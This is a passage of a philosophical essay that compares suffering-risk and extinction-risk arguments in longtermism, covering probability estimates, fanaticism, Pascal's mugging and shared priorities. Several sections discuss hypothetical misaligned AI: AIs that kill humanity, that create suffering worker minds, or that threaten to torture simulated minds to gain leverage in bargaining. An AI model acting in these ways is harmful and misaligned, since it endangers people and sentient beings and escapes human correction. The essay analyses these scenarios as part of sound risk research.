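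The obvious answer is that each route is a chain of events, all of which have to happen. If a route has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. People also get this wrong, because a detailed story often seems more likely to them than a vague one, even though adding details can only make it less likely.

Both observations are correct, and engineers combine them in fault trees, diagrams that show which failures must occur together and which are enough on their own. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* includes fault trees among the methods it surveys. A very simple tree for astronomical suffering might have ten independent routes with five steps each.

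| Chance of each step | One route | At least one of ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 27% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Going from one route to ten raises the probability at most tenfold, but lowering the chance of each step from 50% to 10% reduces it by a factor of more than 2,000. So the number of routes matters much less than how likely the steps are, which depends on facts about AI, minds and politics and can't be worked out from the structure of the argument.

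The routes are not fully independent either. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* notes that some would remain possible even if digital minds were impossible. But many others depend on digital minds, and nearly all depend on a very large civilisation. Suppose that ten routes all require some condition with a probability of 2%, and that each has a 50% chance if the condition holds. Each route still has a probability of 1%, but the chance of at least one is 2%, compared with 9.6% if the routes were independent. If the shared condition instead has a probability of 20%, and each route has a 5% chance given that condition, the chance of at least one is 8%.

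Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, points out that in most models of AI catastrophe several steps must all happen, and argues that the spread of possible risks around the central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Suppose, for example, that each of five steps has a chance of either 10% or 90%, and we have no idea which. The average probability of the whole chain is about 3%, but the probability is below 1% in 26 of the 32 possible combinations and 59% in the one where every step is at 90%. We would then probably be living in a low-risk world, with a small chance of living in a very dangerous one.

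This doesn't give someone who maximises expected value a reason to dismiss s-risks, because expected value depends on the average. Bates is also writing about AI catastrophe in general, so anyone who uses long chains against the suffering argument has to explain why the chain that leads to extinction is shorter. It may well be, because extinction doesn't require large numbers of sentient beings to suffer.

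The disjunctive argument also applies to any happy minds an indifferent AI might create, though Althaus and Gloor suspect it would create fewer happy minds than unhappy ones. What people value is complex and covers only a small part of what is possible, so the two think more arrangements of matter would amount to severe suffering than to anything people would value highly. This depends on a demanding idea of value, and the difference may disappear if simple pleasure counts.

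### What the published estimates are worth

Michael Aird compiled a database of existential risk estimates, which he last updated in May 2020. His introduction, *Database of existential risk estimates*, describes it as covering existential risks and "similarly extreme outcomes". The main sheet has headings for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, but none for suffering.

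Estimates of the risk from AI differ by as much as a factor of a thousand, although they don't all measure the same thing. James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%, and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, put it at about 10%. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave 50% for an existential catastrophe from AI.

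Simple subtraction can't turn these figures into a baseline for suffering risk, because some of them may already include it. A 2017 survey of AI experts gave a figure of 5% for outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". A respondent who expected AI to cause astronomical suffering would have had to give the same answer as one who expected it to kill everyone. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which on most definitions includes at least the worst s-risks.

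No comparable set of estimates seems to exist for suffering risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, and argues only that treating that probability as negligible is unreasonable. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that s-risks are highly probable either. Daniel comes closest to an estimate by comparing s-risks with extinction, but he gives no number.

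Caviola and Saad's survey has the most relevant evidence from experts. They asked respondents to assume that machine learning produces the first digital mind by 2040, and then to rate the total welfare of digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20% expected the total to be negative. Those who expected negative welfare mentioned monotonous work, a lack of legal protection, and training that relies on punishment. The optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, or that happy ones would be more productive.

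The 20% is a share of respondents, not the probability of an s-risk, and the question was about the first decade, long before anything could happen on a cosmic scale. The median respondent expected digital minds to have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, which is far less than the definition of an s-risk requires. But the question was about net welfare, so a respondent who expected vast suffering and even more happiness would have counted as an optimist. The survey gives a reason not to assume that digital minds will be happy, but it provides very little information about astronomical suffering.

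Even the estimates for extinction have a weak basis. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose figures are in the database, called all his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again. Aird warns that many of the forecasters had probably seen one another's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the numbers in *The Precipice*, suggests that it may be right to remain uncertain even about orders of magnitude after much research. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

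If the forecasts are that unreliable, the case for working on extinction loses much of its support too. People who work on extinction can't demand a precise probability of astronomical suffering while relying on extinction estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. But many people have at least tried to estimate the risk of extinction, and several have put it above 1%. It is consistent to give more weight to a danger that many forecasters have examined.

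### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Even if astronomical suffering is very unlikely, expected value may favour working to prevent it because so much suffering would be at stake. Critics can object that this reasoning is fanatical, which in decision theory means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any moderate outcome that is certain.

The classic example is Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) replaces the infinite reward with a large finite one. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that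 the mugger will do it. The expected return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, which Pascal values more than his wallet, so he hands it over.

Daniel told his audience that if they remembered only one thing about the probability of s-risks, it should be that "this is not Pascal's wager". As he sees it, the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another. Worries about s-risks rely on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. That is better evidence, but the difference doesn't establish how high the probability is. Daniel claims only that reasoning from this kind of evidence could in principle show that the probability is not negligible.

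Baumann replies more concretely in the Sentientism interview that he doesn't think of s-risks as a Pascal's mugging, because factory farming is already a moral catastrophe of enormous scale and it isn't crazy to think that something similar could happen on a larger scale with more advanced technology. The mugger's promise to repay people with magic has no such precedent. Factory farming is good evidence that a powerful civilisation can cause immense suffering through indifference, but much weaker evidence that such a civilisation will spread across galaxies. Baumann also warns against fanaticism in the everyday sense, and recommends humility and pluralism about values over extremism about any one of them.

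Neither reply would be enough if the probability were tiny. One response would be to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. DiGiovanni cites recent philosophers, including Bradley Monton, on the view that it is irrational to prefer reducing a minute chance of a terrible outcome to reducing a much likelier and milder one. The Center for Reducing Suffering grants that a threshold would let Pascal refuse the mugger, but says any particular choice, such as one in a million or one in a billion, feels somewhat arbitrary.

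Another difficulty, besides arbitrariness, comes from *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, in which Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability. But after 50,000 such trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer at all. Accepting every trade is reckless, but stopping at some point is timid, because it means refusing an enormously larger gain to avoid a very small extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of these three unattractive features.

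Wilkinson defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject fanaticism must either judge structurally identical choices differently or let their judgements depend absurdly on tiny differences in probability. If he is right, showing that the suffering argument is fanatical would not refute it. Most people will probably still think that Pascal should have kept his wallet, and for them it matters whether the charge of fanaticism applies only to suffering risk.

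In 2017, Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggested that the risk of extinction in the next century is probably at least 3%, and that $100 billion might plausibly reduce it by one percentage point. Aird, whose database includes these figures, isn't sure whether Todd meant the second as a real guess or an illustration. Suppose that the probability of an s-risk is 0.1% (purely an assumption), that the same money would remove the same fraction of it, and that every dollar does equal good.

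| | Extinction | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability that it happens** | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Chance that $100 billion prevents it** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,000 |
| **Chance that $1 billion prevents it** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| **Chance that $10,000 prevents it** | 1 in a billion | 1 in 30 billion |

On these assumptions, someone who ignores chances below one in a million should object to both $10,000 donations and to neither of the larger sums. A threshold gives a reason to accept one argument and reject the other only if it falls between their two chances, which differ by a factor of 30 in every row. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, spending $1 billion to reduce extinction risk is just acceptable, but spending the same amount to reduce suffering risk is not.

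It seems wrong to apply a threshold to one person's contribution, though. A voter in a large national election may have one chance in many millions of deciding the result, and few people would call voting fanatical. It makes more sense to ask what everyone's efforts could achieve together. At $100 billion, the chances for both projects in the table are well above any threshold anyone is likely to propose for ignoring a chance altogether.

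That would change if s-risks were far less likely than 0.1%. If their probability were one in a billion, the same $100 billion would have a one in three billion chance of preventing astronomical suffering, but still a one in a hundred chance of preventing extinction. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million could then call the suffering argument fanatical and still accept the extinction argument.

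## Do the two concerns recommend the same actions?

People concerned about suffering risk and people concerned about extinction risk can share a good deal of work on AI, but they have less reason to agree about other dangers. A disaster shelter, for example, is a good safeguard against extinction but may make astronomical suffering slightly more likely. This suggests that suffering risk is not just a further step beyond extinction risk, because if it were, people who took it seriously would do more of what opponents of extinction already do.

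In 2018, Lukas Gloor compared measures of this kind from the standpoint of values he calls "downside-focused." Given what people know about the world, these values mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, while "upside-focused" values mainly recommend bringing about very good ones. The label depends on facts as well as values. A classical utilitarian is upside-focused if she thinks people can do more to create happiness than to prevent suffering, but she would become downside-focused if she came to expect a terrible future. Gloor's rough guess is that a person is downside-focused if they give extreme suffering at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times the weight of the best possible happiness.

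### Shelters and pandemics

A disaster shelter is a stocked refuge where a few people could survive a pandemic and later rebuild. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel gives building shelters and preventing deadly pandemics as examples of work that may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, doesn't change how the future goes if humanity survives. At best, this work does nothing about suffering risk. It could also increase that risk, because a surviving humanity may settle space.

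Gloor thinks the size of this harm depends on whether the catastrophe would have prevented space settlement or only delayed it. He puts the chance of only a delay at 80% or more for pandemics and nuclear war, relying largely on conversations with other researchers. Even a million-year delay matters little on a cosmic timescale. He therefore estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make space settlement only 10–20% more likely.

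Gloor also thinks the second civilisation would more likely than not be worse than the present one, with harsher values or less stable politics, though he is not confident about this. Preventing a pandemic would therefore raise suffering risk by making space settlement more likely, but also lower it by avoiding a recovery in which people might treat one another, and any digital minds, more cruelly. Gloor tentatively concludes that the increase is larger.

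The case against shelters is stronger, because a shelter helps humanity recover from a pandemic rather than preventing one. Gloor judges that making recovery more likely, if it had no other effect, would be bad from a downside-focused point of view. People worried about extinction value shelters for the same reason, since shelters could save the long-term future even when most of the people alive can't be saved. But if humanity would have recovered anyway, a shelter might mainly let the survivors start from a better position, which could make the future less cruel.

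### AI alignment

Unlike a virus, an AI that kills everyone could go on to create suffering minds, in its simulations or as its workers. Gloor argues that an AI that cared about suffering might instead run fewer and less detailed simulations of evolution, or use slightly less efficient worker programs that were happy most of the time. Successful alignment could therefore prevent both extinction and a great deal of suffering, so people who worry about either have a reason to support it.

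Even within AI safety, some work can matter much more for one risk than for the other. Daniel's toy example is an AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, because an AI that was going to kill everyone would probably have done so long before then. But it would limit any suffering the AI caused to a thousand years instead of billions. Someone who hoped a friendly AI would look after a flourishing galaxy might even want to leave out the automatic shutdown.

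DiGiovanni claims more generally in his guide that solving alignment appears to be neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. It may not be sufficient because an aligned AI does what people want, and those people may be cruel or indifferent. For example, Gloor suggests that people might overlook the suffering of animals in simulations of nature run for their beauty, or of characters in sophisticated virtual-reality games. Even people with good intentions may understand too little about bargaining to train an AI to decide well which threats to resist and which concessions to make in a standoff with a rival.

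Preventing the worst suffering may not require alignment, because people who fail to give an AI human values could still influence what kind of misaligned AI they get. For example, they might build one that isn't spiteful. So someone who is almost certain that alignment will fail has little hope of preventing extinction by AI, but may still be able to prevent the worst suffering.

Alignment work could also make some s-risks more likely. Gloor worries about a "near miss", an AI whose goals are close to human values but slightly wrong. For example, an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand what makes a mind happy and fill space with minds that are often miserable. A paperclip maximiser would have no such reason to create minds, although it might create some as workers. A rival could also blackmail an AI with human values by threatening to torture people. It would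 gain nothing by making that threat to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

In 2018 Gloor judged that alignment work overall was roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused values if researchers paid little attention to suffering risks, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid the worst failures. He expected people focused on suffering and people focused on extinction to agree a lot on methods. Both groups benefit from "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, and from more time to find mistakes. But he thought their differences might grow if researchers believed they had little time. For example, a team with one year to prevent a takeover may not want to spend three months making sure that a failure would not cause suffering.

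In a later essay addressed to alignment researchers, he wrote that it is hard to tell whether more alignment work increases or decreases s-risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even if all the researchers who worry about extinction stopped, so these researchers' net effect on s-risks is probably small either way. He thinks measures aimed directly at s-risks would have a larger effect, and that combining them with alignment work could make alignment more likely while reducing s-risks overall.

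Gloor also thinks that alignment researchers may be the best people to work on those measures. The first people to work on s-risks, including Gloor, chose the subject because such outcomes would be so bad by their values, and they had no special knowledge of how to build AI. But the most promising measures often involve designing or training advanced AI systems. For instance, researchers might try to prevent training from producing the AI equivalent of sadism or vindictiveness. Work on the two concerns therefore requires similar skills, but an alignment researcher would have to take on different tasks to reduce s-risks.

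### Conflict between AI systems and concern for digital minds

Preventing conflict between AI systems is more central to suffering risk than to extinction risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a list of its work up to 2026, describes the group's goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI. One of the list's main subjects is "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how parties negotiate that leave each at least as well off as before, however the negotiation would otherwise have gone.

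Suppose two AIs are competing for resources, and one threatens to torture simulated minds if the other refuses its demands. The second AI could adopt another goal in advance, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and care about it exactly as much as it cares about preventing the torture. The first AI could then threaten to delete the file instead. The threat would be just as effective, but nobody would suffer if the negotiation failed. In practice, each AI would have to be sure that the other had the goals it claimed.

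A war between AIs could also kill everyone on Earth, so people who worry about extinction have good reason to prevent one. The worthless file could greatly reduce suffering risk, but it would do little to prevent extinction, because it changes only what happens to the simulated minds if a threat is carried out.

Laws against mistreating sentient software would not stop a pandemic or a hostile AI, and they would help only in a future where people or their chosen successors remained in control. Gloor makes the same point about efforts to improve society's values in general. So people who expect AI to take over soon have less reason to work on such laws, whichever of the two risks worries them more.

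People who accept the extinction argument should still welcome concern for digital minds, because it would improve the future they want to save. Gloor imagines a future in which 99% of a vast population flourish and 1% suffer greatly because of some particular problem. Solving that problem would be good on almost every moral view, but very few views imply that we should prevent the whole future to avoid the suffering. Whether people concerned about extinction and people concerned about suffering agree therefore depends on how someone proposes to reduce the suffering, as well as on how much of it there is.

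### Is humanity's survival good in expectation?

People who expect the future to be bad on balance have a more basic disagreement with those who work to prevent extinction. In 2018 Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that survival is good in expectation, mainly because humanity's descendants will probably want roughly what people today would want if they thought carefully about it, and will have the technology to achieve it. They estimated that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims that people today would endorse on reflection as on directly opposite aims.

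They also offered reasons to prevent extinction that were meant to persuade people who give priority to suffering. If humans died out, some other species might settle the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. Humans might also relieve suffering on other planets if they survived. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate.

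DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that the case is much less secure than this. His moral objection is to the total view, which implies that a world of perfect happiness can be worse than one with any amount of agony. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion blissful people, each with a welfare of 100, for a total of 10¹². Another has 20 billion people in agony, each at −100, and 4 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at +1. Its total is −2 × 10¹² + 4 × 10¹² = 2 × 10¹², so on the total view it is twice as good.

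DiGiovanni concedes that suffering-focused views also have implausible implications, and that every theory of population must give up at least one principle that seems obviously true. So his objection gives people a reason to be less certain of any conclusion that depends on the total view, including the conclusion that survival is good, but it doesn't refute that view.

When discussing humanity's own future, he also argues that what people value is complex while severe suffering is simple. If so, a future in which only some things go well could contain a lot that is bad and little that is good.

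Wild animals are a harder case, because humans might one day end their suffering on Earth. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. But he points out that humans might also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths adds one Earth's worth of expected wild-animal suffering, which would cancel out the benefit of ending all such suffering on Earth. He describes the one-in-a-million figure as conservative, but nobody has good evidence for it.

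The argument about other species depends on how likely they are to settle space if humans go extinct, and on how much suffering they would cause compared with humans. If that probability is p and they would cause x times as much suffering, human settlement leads to less expected suffering than extinction only if x is greater than 1/p. With p = 20%, for example, the other species would have to cause more than five times as much suffering as humans.

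In a similar case, Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause one unit of suffering and that humans would cause half a unit if human values stayed in control. If there is a 50% chance that human values lose control, and the result is then as bad as with aliens, human settlement causes 0.75 units in expectation (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1). Extinction would then lead to more suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving later was above 75%, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. Both calculations are about who settles space after human extinction, so they don't apply in the same way to an AI that wipes out humanity and then settles space itself.

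Another common argument is that survival preserves "option value". If humanity survives, later generations can decide whether to settle space, whereas extinction is irreversible. Gloor replies that this assumes wise and compassionate people willing to change course will control the future, in which case most of the danger is already over. The worst suffering is likely to occur in futures where such people have lost control. DiGiovanni adds in his guide that if settlers leave before humanity decides, the distances between them could make any later agreement very difficult. Gloor still gives option value some weight because later generations will know more, but he doesn't think a small credence in upside-focused values is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority.

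In 2022 Jacy Reese Anthis listed and weighted the main arguments on both sides, and found that many of the same facts support opposite conclusions. Humans did not set out to make farmed animals suffer, which might suggest that suffering will decline as people gain more control over the world. But people could now end factory farming and choose not to, which suggests the opposite. The future also looks better if most beings who can suffer are able to leave a bad situation or bargain for a better one than if most are small programs that can do neither.

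Anthis combined the weights in several ways. The overall value of human expansion came out as highly negative about 30% of the time, slightly negative 40%, slightly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. He warned readers to treat all such numbers with great caution. If reasonable ways of combining the arguments give both positive and negative results, people who argue for preventing extinction should not assume that the future will be very good, though the exercise can't show that it will be bad.

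### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate counts only suffering and leaves out happiness, so it doesn't imply that the future will probably be bad overall. A galaxy with a thousand blissful beings for every miserable one would still contain more suffering than an empty galaxy. Someone who accepts the extinction argument could therefore put that chance at 70%, or even 99%, and still want humanity to settle space.

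Tomasik used the same percentage in his 2013 forum essay. He wrote that he would press a button to prevent space colonisation if he had to decide at once, but that real projects have other effects. A nuclear war, for example, would be much more likely to damage civilisation than to end it, and the survivors might be more tribal and less humane when they eventually settled space.

He illustrated this with a calculation about preventing nuclear winter, the long period of cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war. He gave bad colonisation a value of −1 and good colonisation +1, so with a 70% chance of the first, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He then put the probability that nuclear winter would permanently halt technology at 0.004. Preventing this makes colonisation more likely, which has an expected value of

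(−0.4)(0.004) = −0.0016.

For every permanent halt, he supposed that there would be about 40 nuclear disasters from which civilisation recovered, so their probability is 0.004 × 40 = 0.16. He assumed that avoiding such a disaster makes the future 5% less barbaric. This could be because a war has a 5% chance of changing the value of the future from −1 to −2. With a 20% probability of colonisation, the benefit is

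(0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = +0.0016.

The total is therefore

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = 0.

Tomasik says he rigged the numbers to give this result, though he thought them fairly plausible. The calculation shows that a project's indirect effects can be as important as its effect on survival, but not whether preventing nuclear war is good or bad, because small changes to the assumptions reverse the sign of the result.

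| Assumption | Effect of more colonisation | Effect of a less barbaric future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tomasik's numbers** | −0.0016 | +0.0016 | 0 |
| **The future is 1% less barbaric, not 5%** | −0.0016 | +0.0003 | −0.0013 |
| **The future is 10% less barbaric** | −0.0016 | +0.0032 | +0.0016 |
| **Colonisation has a 20% chance in both terms** | −0.0003 | +0.0016 | +0.0013 |

The last row corrects what seems to be an inconsistency. Tomasik treats colonisation as certain once nuclear winter is averted in his first term, but gives it a probability of 20% in his second. Using 20% in both makes the harm five times smaller, and preventing nuclear winter then comes out as good, even for someone who would press the button.

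In an update of 19 March 2013, Tomasik himself wrote that after further reading he was less convinced by his own argument and more worried that people working against extinction might be causing astronomical amounts of net suffering in expectation, though he hoped to learn more. A day earlier, he had added to the same essay a section on why suffering reducers should remain allies of people who want to colonise space.

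### Why suffering reducers advise cooperation

Tomasik's main reason for cooperating is strategic. He thinks somebody will continue to develop the technology whatever suffering reducers do, and that its developers will end up with most of the power. Suffering reducers would have only a tiny chance of complete victory if they fought the developers, but a much better chance of getting part of what they want through a compromise in which they accept space settlement and the settlers take more care to prevent suffering.

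He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better over time if neither does. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray. Similarly, if one donor gives $1,000 to promote space settlement and another gives $1,000 to oppose it, their gifts may cancel out. Both would do better if the $2,000 went to something they agree on, such as preventing conflict between AIs.

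Tomasik also fears that hostility would ruin the reputation of anyone who wants to reduce suffering, as the Unabomber's violence hurt the reputation of other critics of technology. DiGiovanni too opposes any attempt to increase the risk of extinction, and argues only that people may reasonably choose to work on something other than preventing it.

These reasons depend partly on circumstances, since a group that could easily get its way would have less to gain from compromise. Gloor gives a more general reason. He imagines two altruists who agree that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. If the pessimist were entitled to sabotage the optimist's work, the optimist would be equally entitled to sabotage the pessimist's. Because they have identical values, the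 danger comes from acting ruthlessly on one's own best guess and is not specific to suffering-focused ethics.

Gloor thinks cooperation imposes duties on both sides. People who give priority to suffering should not increase the risk of extinction, and people who work to prevent extinction should make up for any harm they may do, as judged by other people's values, for example by supporting work on s-risks from AI. Knutsson's rule that measures against extinction should not increase the risk of severe suffering is stricter, because it would forbid some measures even if their supporters offered something in return.

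### Better futures and common ground

More recent work has shifted some attention from whether humanity survives to how good its future will be. *Better Futures*, Forethought's 2025 series by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is an example. If, at the limits of its estimates, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future achieves 10% of the best feasible value, the expected loss from extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of that value. The expected loss from surviving futures that fall short of the best is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, or 36 times as much.

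This gives people with upside-focused values a reason of their own to care about what happens after humanity survives. But improving the future may be much harder than preventing extinction, so it isn't necessarily 36 times as effective. This also isn't an argument for working on suffering risk, since most of the 72% could be happiness that nobody ever creates.

In March 2025, participants in the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week considered much the same question when they debated whether additional effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives. The second option covers both making a pleasant future wonderful and removing the misery from a terrible one, so someone might choose it without being concerned about suffering risk at all.

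Others have looked for common ground in risk factors, which are conditions that make many kinds of disaster more likely. Escalating conflict, sadistic leaders and general indifference to suffering could all contribute to s-risks, and the first two could also contribute to extinction. Risk factors may be much more dangerous in combination than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a sadistic dictator can do far more harm with both advanced AI and no rivals than with only one of these advantages. If risk factors do combine this way, it may be better to keep all of them fairly low than to eliminate one and ignore the rest.

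Many people can support this approach, but that is also a weakness from the point of view of suffering risk. DiGiovanni observes in his guide that people already work to reduce political polarisation because they want better government, so anyone who joins them to prevent s-risks may add little. His more targeted proposals include research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses. Fewer people have other reasons to do this work, so more of it may go undone unless people worried about suffering risk do it.

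## Is suffering risk a stop on a slippery slope?

The extinction and suffering arguments share some premises, so a doubt about those counts against both, but a doubt about a premise that only one of them uses can leave the other intact. Someone who rejects the extinction argument may therefore still have to answer the suffering argument, which means suffering risk is not simply the next step down a slope. The slope picture is still partly right, because people who get used to one kind of reasoning about the far future may find the other easier to accept.

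### The stops that people have named

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the image of the train in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She described two groups of grantmakers. One tried to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, while the other tried to be the best utilitarian economists and bring rigour to ordinary philanthropy. The economists got off the train when the philosophers reached a very unintuitive stop, where they wanted to give up every other goal and focus only on existential risk because of Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. The philosophers stayed on, and Cotra added that "there may be further stops", but she did not say there what they were.

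The writers who took up the image of a slippery slope mostly filled the gap in it with things other than suffering risk. Suffering risk would be an easy choice, because it concerns the same distant future as extinction risk and sounds more extreme.

The blogger Sam Atis used the train metaphor for a series of challenges to utilitarianism, which Peter McLaughlin summarises in his reply, *Getting on a different train*. Atis accepts some well-known unwelcome conclusions, including that a surgeon should kill one patient if the organs would save several others, but he balks at two more. The first is that someone who maximises expected value should keep pressing a button that has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, because each press raises expected value by 2%. After ten presses the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything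 is left is about 0.1%. The second is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which DiGiovanni also holds against the total view: enough lives that are barely worth living can make up for any number of lives in agony. Atis finds it crazy to accept vast suffering for the sake of a large population. People who worry about suffering risk would also want to get off the train at this point, and probably earlier.

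Sigal Samuel's (2022) Vox article, *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, describes three increasingly strong forms of longtermism. Weak longtermism holds that the long-term future matters more than people currently think, and strong longtermism holds that it matters more than anything else. "Galaxy-brain longtermism" adds that people should take big risks to make the future utopian. Samuel thinks the total view leads naturally to this last form, because it implies that more good lives are always better. Someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering has little reason to accept it, since the big risks might lead to the suffering she wants to prevent.

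More recently, Chappell (2026) wrote in *The train to crazy town* about the fear that abstract moral reasoning will lead people to neglect the interests of those alive today. His examples of where such reasoning might take them are shrimp, digital minds and speculative risks from AI. Digital minds matter to the suffering argument, but he doesn't mention astronomical suffering as a stop.

The account that comes closest to doing so, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017*, is older than the image. It describes a 2017 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Alexander begins with analysts who evaluate malaria charities and a campaigner for meat substitutes, then looks for stranger people. He meets researchers on wild-animal suffering, who start from ordinary animal welfare. A campaign for cage-free eggs had improved the lives of two hundred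 million hens, but there may be ten quintillion insects, fifty billion for each of those hens. Next he meets people who want to re-engineer the brain to make everyone permanently happy. Finally he talks to people who wonder whether fundamental particles can suffer and, if so, whether some future civilisation should try to destroy physics as it now is.

If particles did suffer, the amount of suffering would be astronomical, but it would already be happening, so it isn't quite the future danger that Daniel described in the same year. Alexander put his encounters in order of strangeness. The ones before particle suffering concern hens, insects and human happiness, and extinction risk is not among them. Nor do they form a chain of reasoning, since a plan to make people happier is no reason to think that an electron can suffer.

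### Two kinds of slope

In a slippery-slope argument, someone objects to a first step that seems acceptable on the grounds that it leads to a later step that does not. The slope can be logical or causal. In a logical slope, any reason that justifies the first step also justifies the last, so nobody who takes the first can consistently refuse the rest. In a causal slope, people who take the first step will end up taking the last, whether or not consistency requires it.

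In "Which Slopes Are Slippery?" (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished the complaint that a slope leads to something horrible from the complaint that any place to stop would be arbitrary. An arbitrary line can still be worth drawing, as with speed limits. There is no deep difference between driving at 30 miles an hour and driving at 31, but there is good reason to set a limit somewhere. Williams also separated reasonable distinctions, which people have good grounds for drawing, from effective ones, which people will keep to in practice. Some distinctions are only reasonable or only effective.

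The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined causal slippery slopes in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003). In one mechanism, the first step makes the next one cheaper. For example, once a city has put cameras on its streets, it costs relatively little to start recording and tracking everyone. In another, the first step changes attitudes, because people tend to treat an existing law as evidence of what is right. Both mechanisms can work even when the two steps have different justifications.

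McLaughlin's reply to Atis describes a logical slope. Atis asked by what principle people should decide when to get off the train, and McLaughlin doubts that there is one. He thinks each new stop follows from impartially weighing everyone's experiences and preferences, with no new premise. For example, if the reason for pressing the button once is that expected value goes up by 2%, the same reason applies to the second press and the tenth. McLaughlin writes that the train might be an "express service", with no way off before the end of the line.

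He supports this with a result by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except possibly the amount of welfare, and someone keeps adding welfare to B without changing anything else. Either B eventually becomes better, and welfare can outweigh every other value, or each additional unit of welfare counts for less and less until further units hardly matter. According to McLaughlin, this dilemma arises for any moral theory that gives welfare some weight and can compare any two options. The second possibility is unattractive to longtermists because their case depends on the size of the future. McLaughlin would rather deny that all options are comparable. He is more than 60% confident that something like this is right, and would keep utilitarianism as a useful model for a limited range of questions.

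McLaughlin's question about new premises is a good test of whether suffering risk lies further down the same logical slope as extinction risk. The suffering argument needs new premises, namely that astronomical suffering is likely enough to matter and that people can predictably make it less likely. Both are largely factual, which partly supports the slope view, because a classical utilitarian who accepts them has no new moral principle to reject. But she can refuse to go further by disputing the facts, which doesn't help someone who has pressed the button once and is deciding whether to press it again.

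Cowen's dilemma is a problem for both arguments, because both depend on adding up welfare over enormous populations. Denying that such populations are always comparable casts doubt on both, so it gives no reason to accept one argument and reject the other.

One way of avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion even leads towards concern about suffering risk. Suppose someone compares worlds first by how much extreme suffering they contain and uses happiness only to break ties. Extra happiness always counts as a tie-breaker, but no amount of it can make a world full of torture better than a world without torture. She seems to have escaped Cowen's dilemma about happiness, but extreme suffering can now swamp everything else, so she has left utilitarianism for a strongly suffering-focused view.

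### A line or a fork

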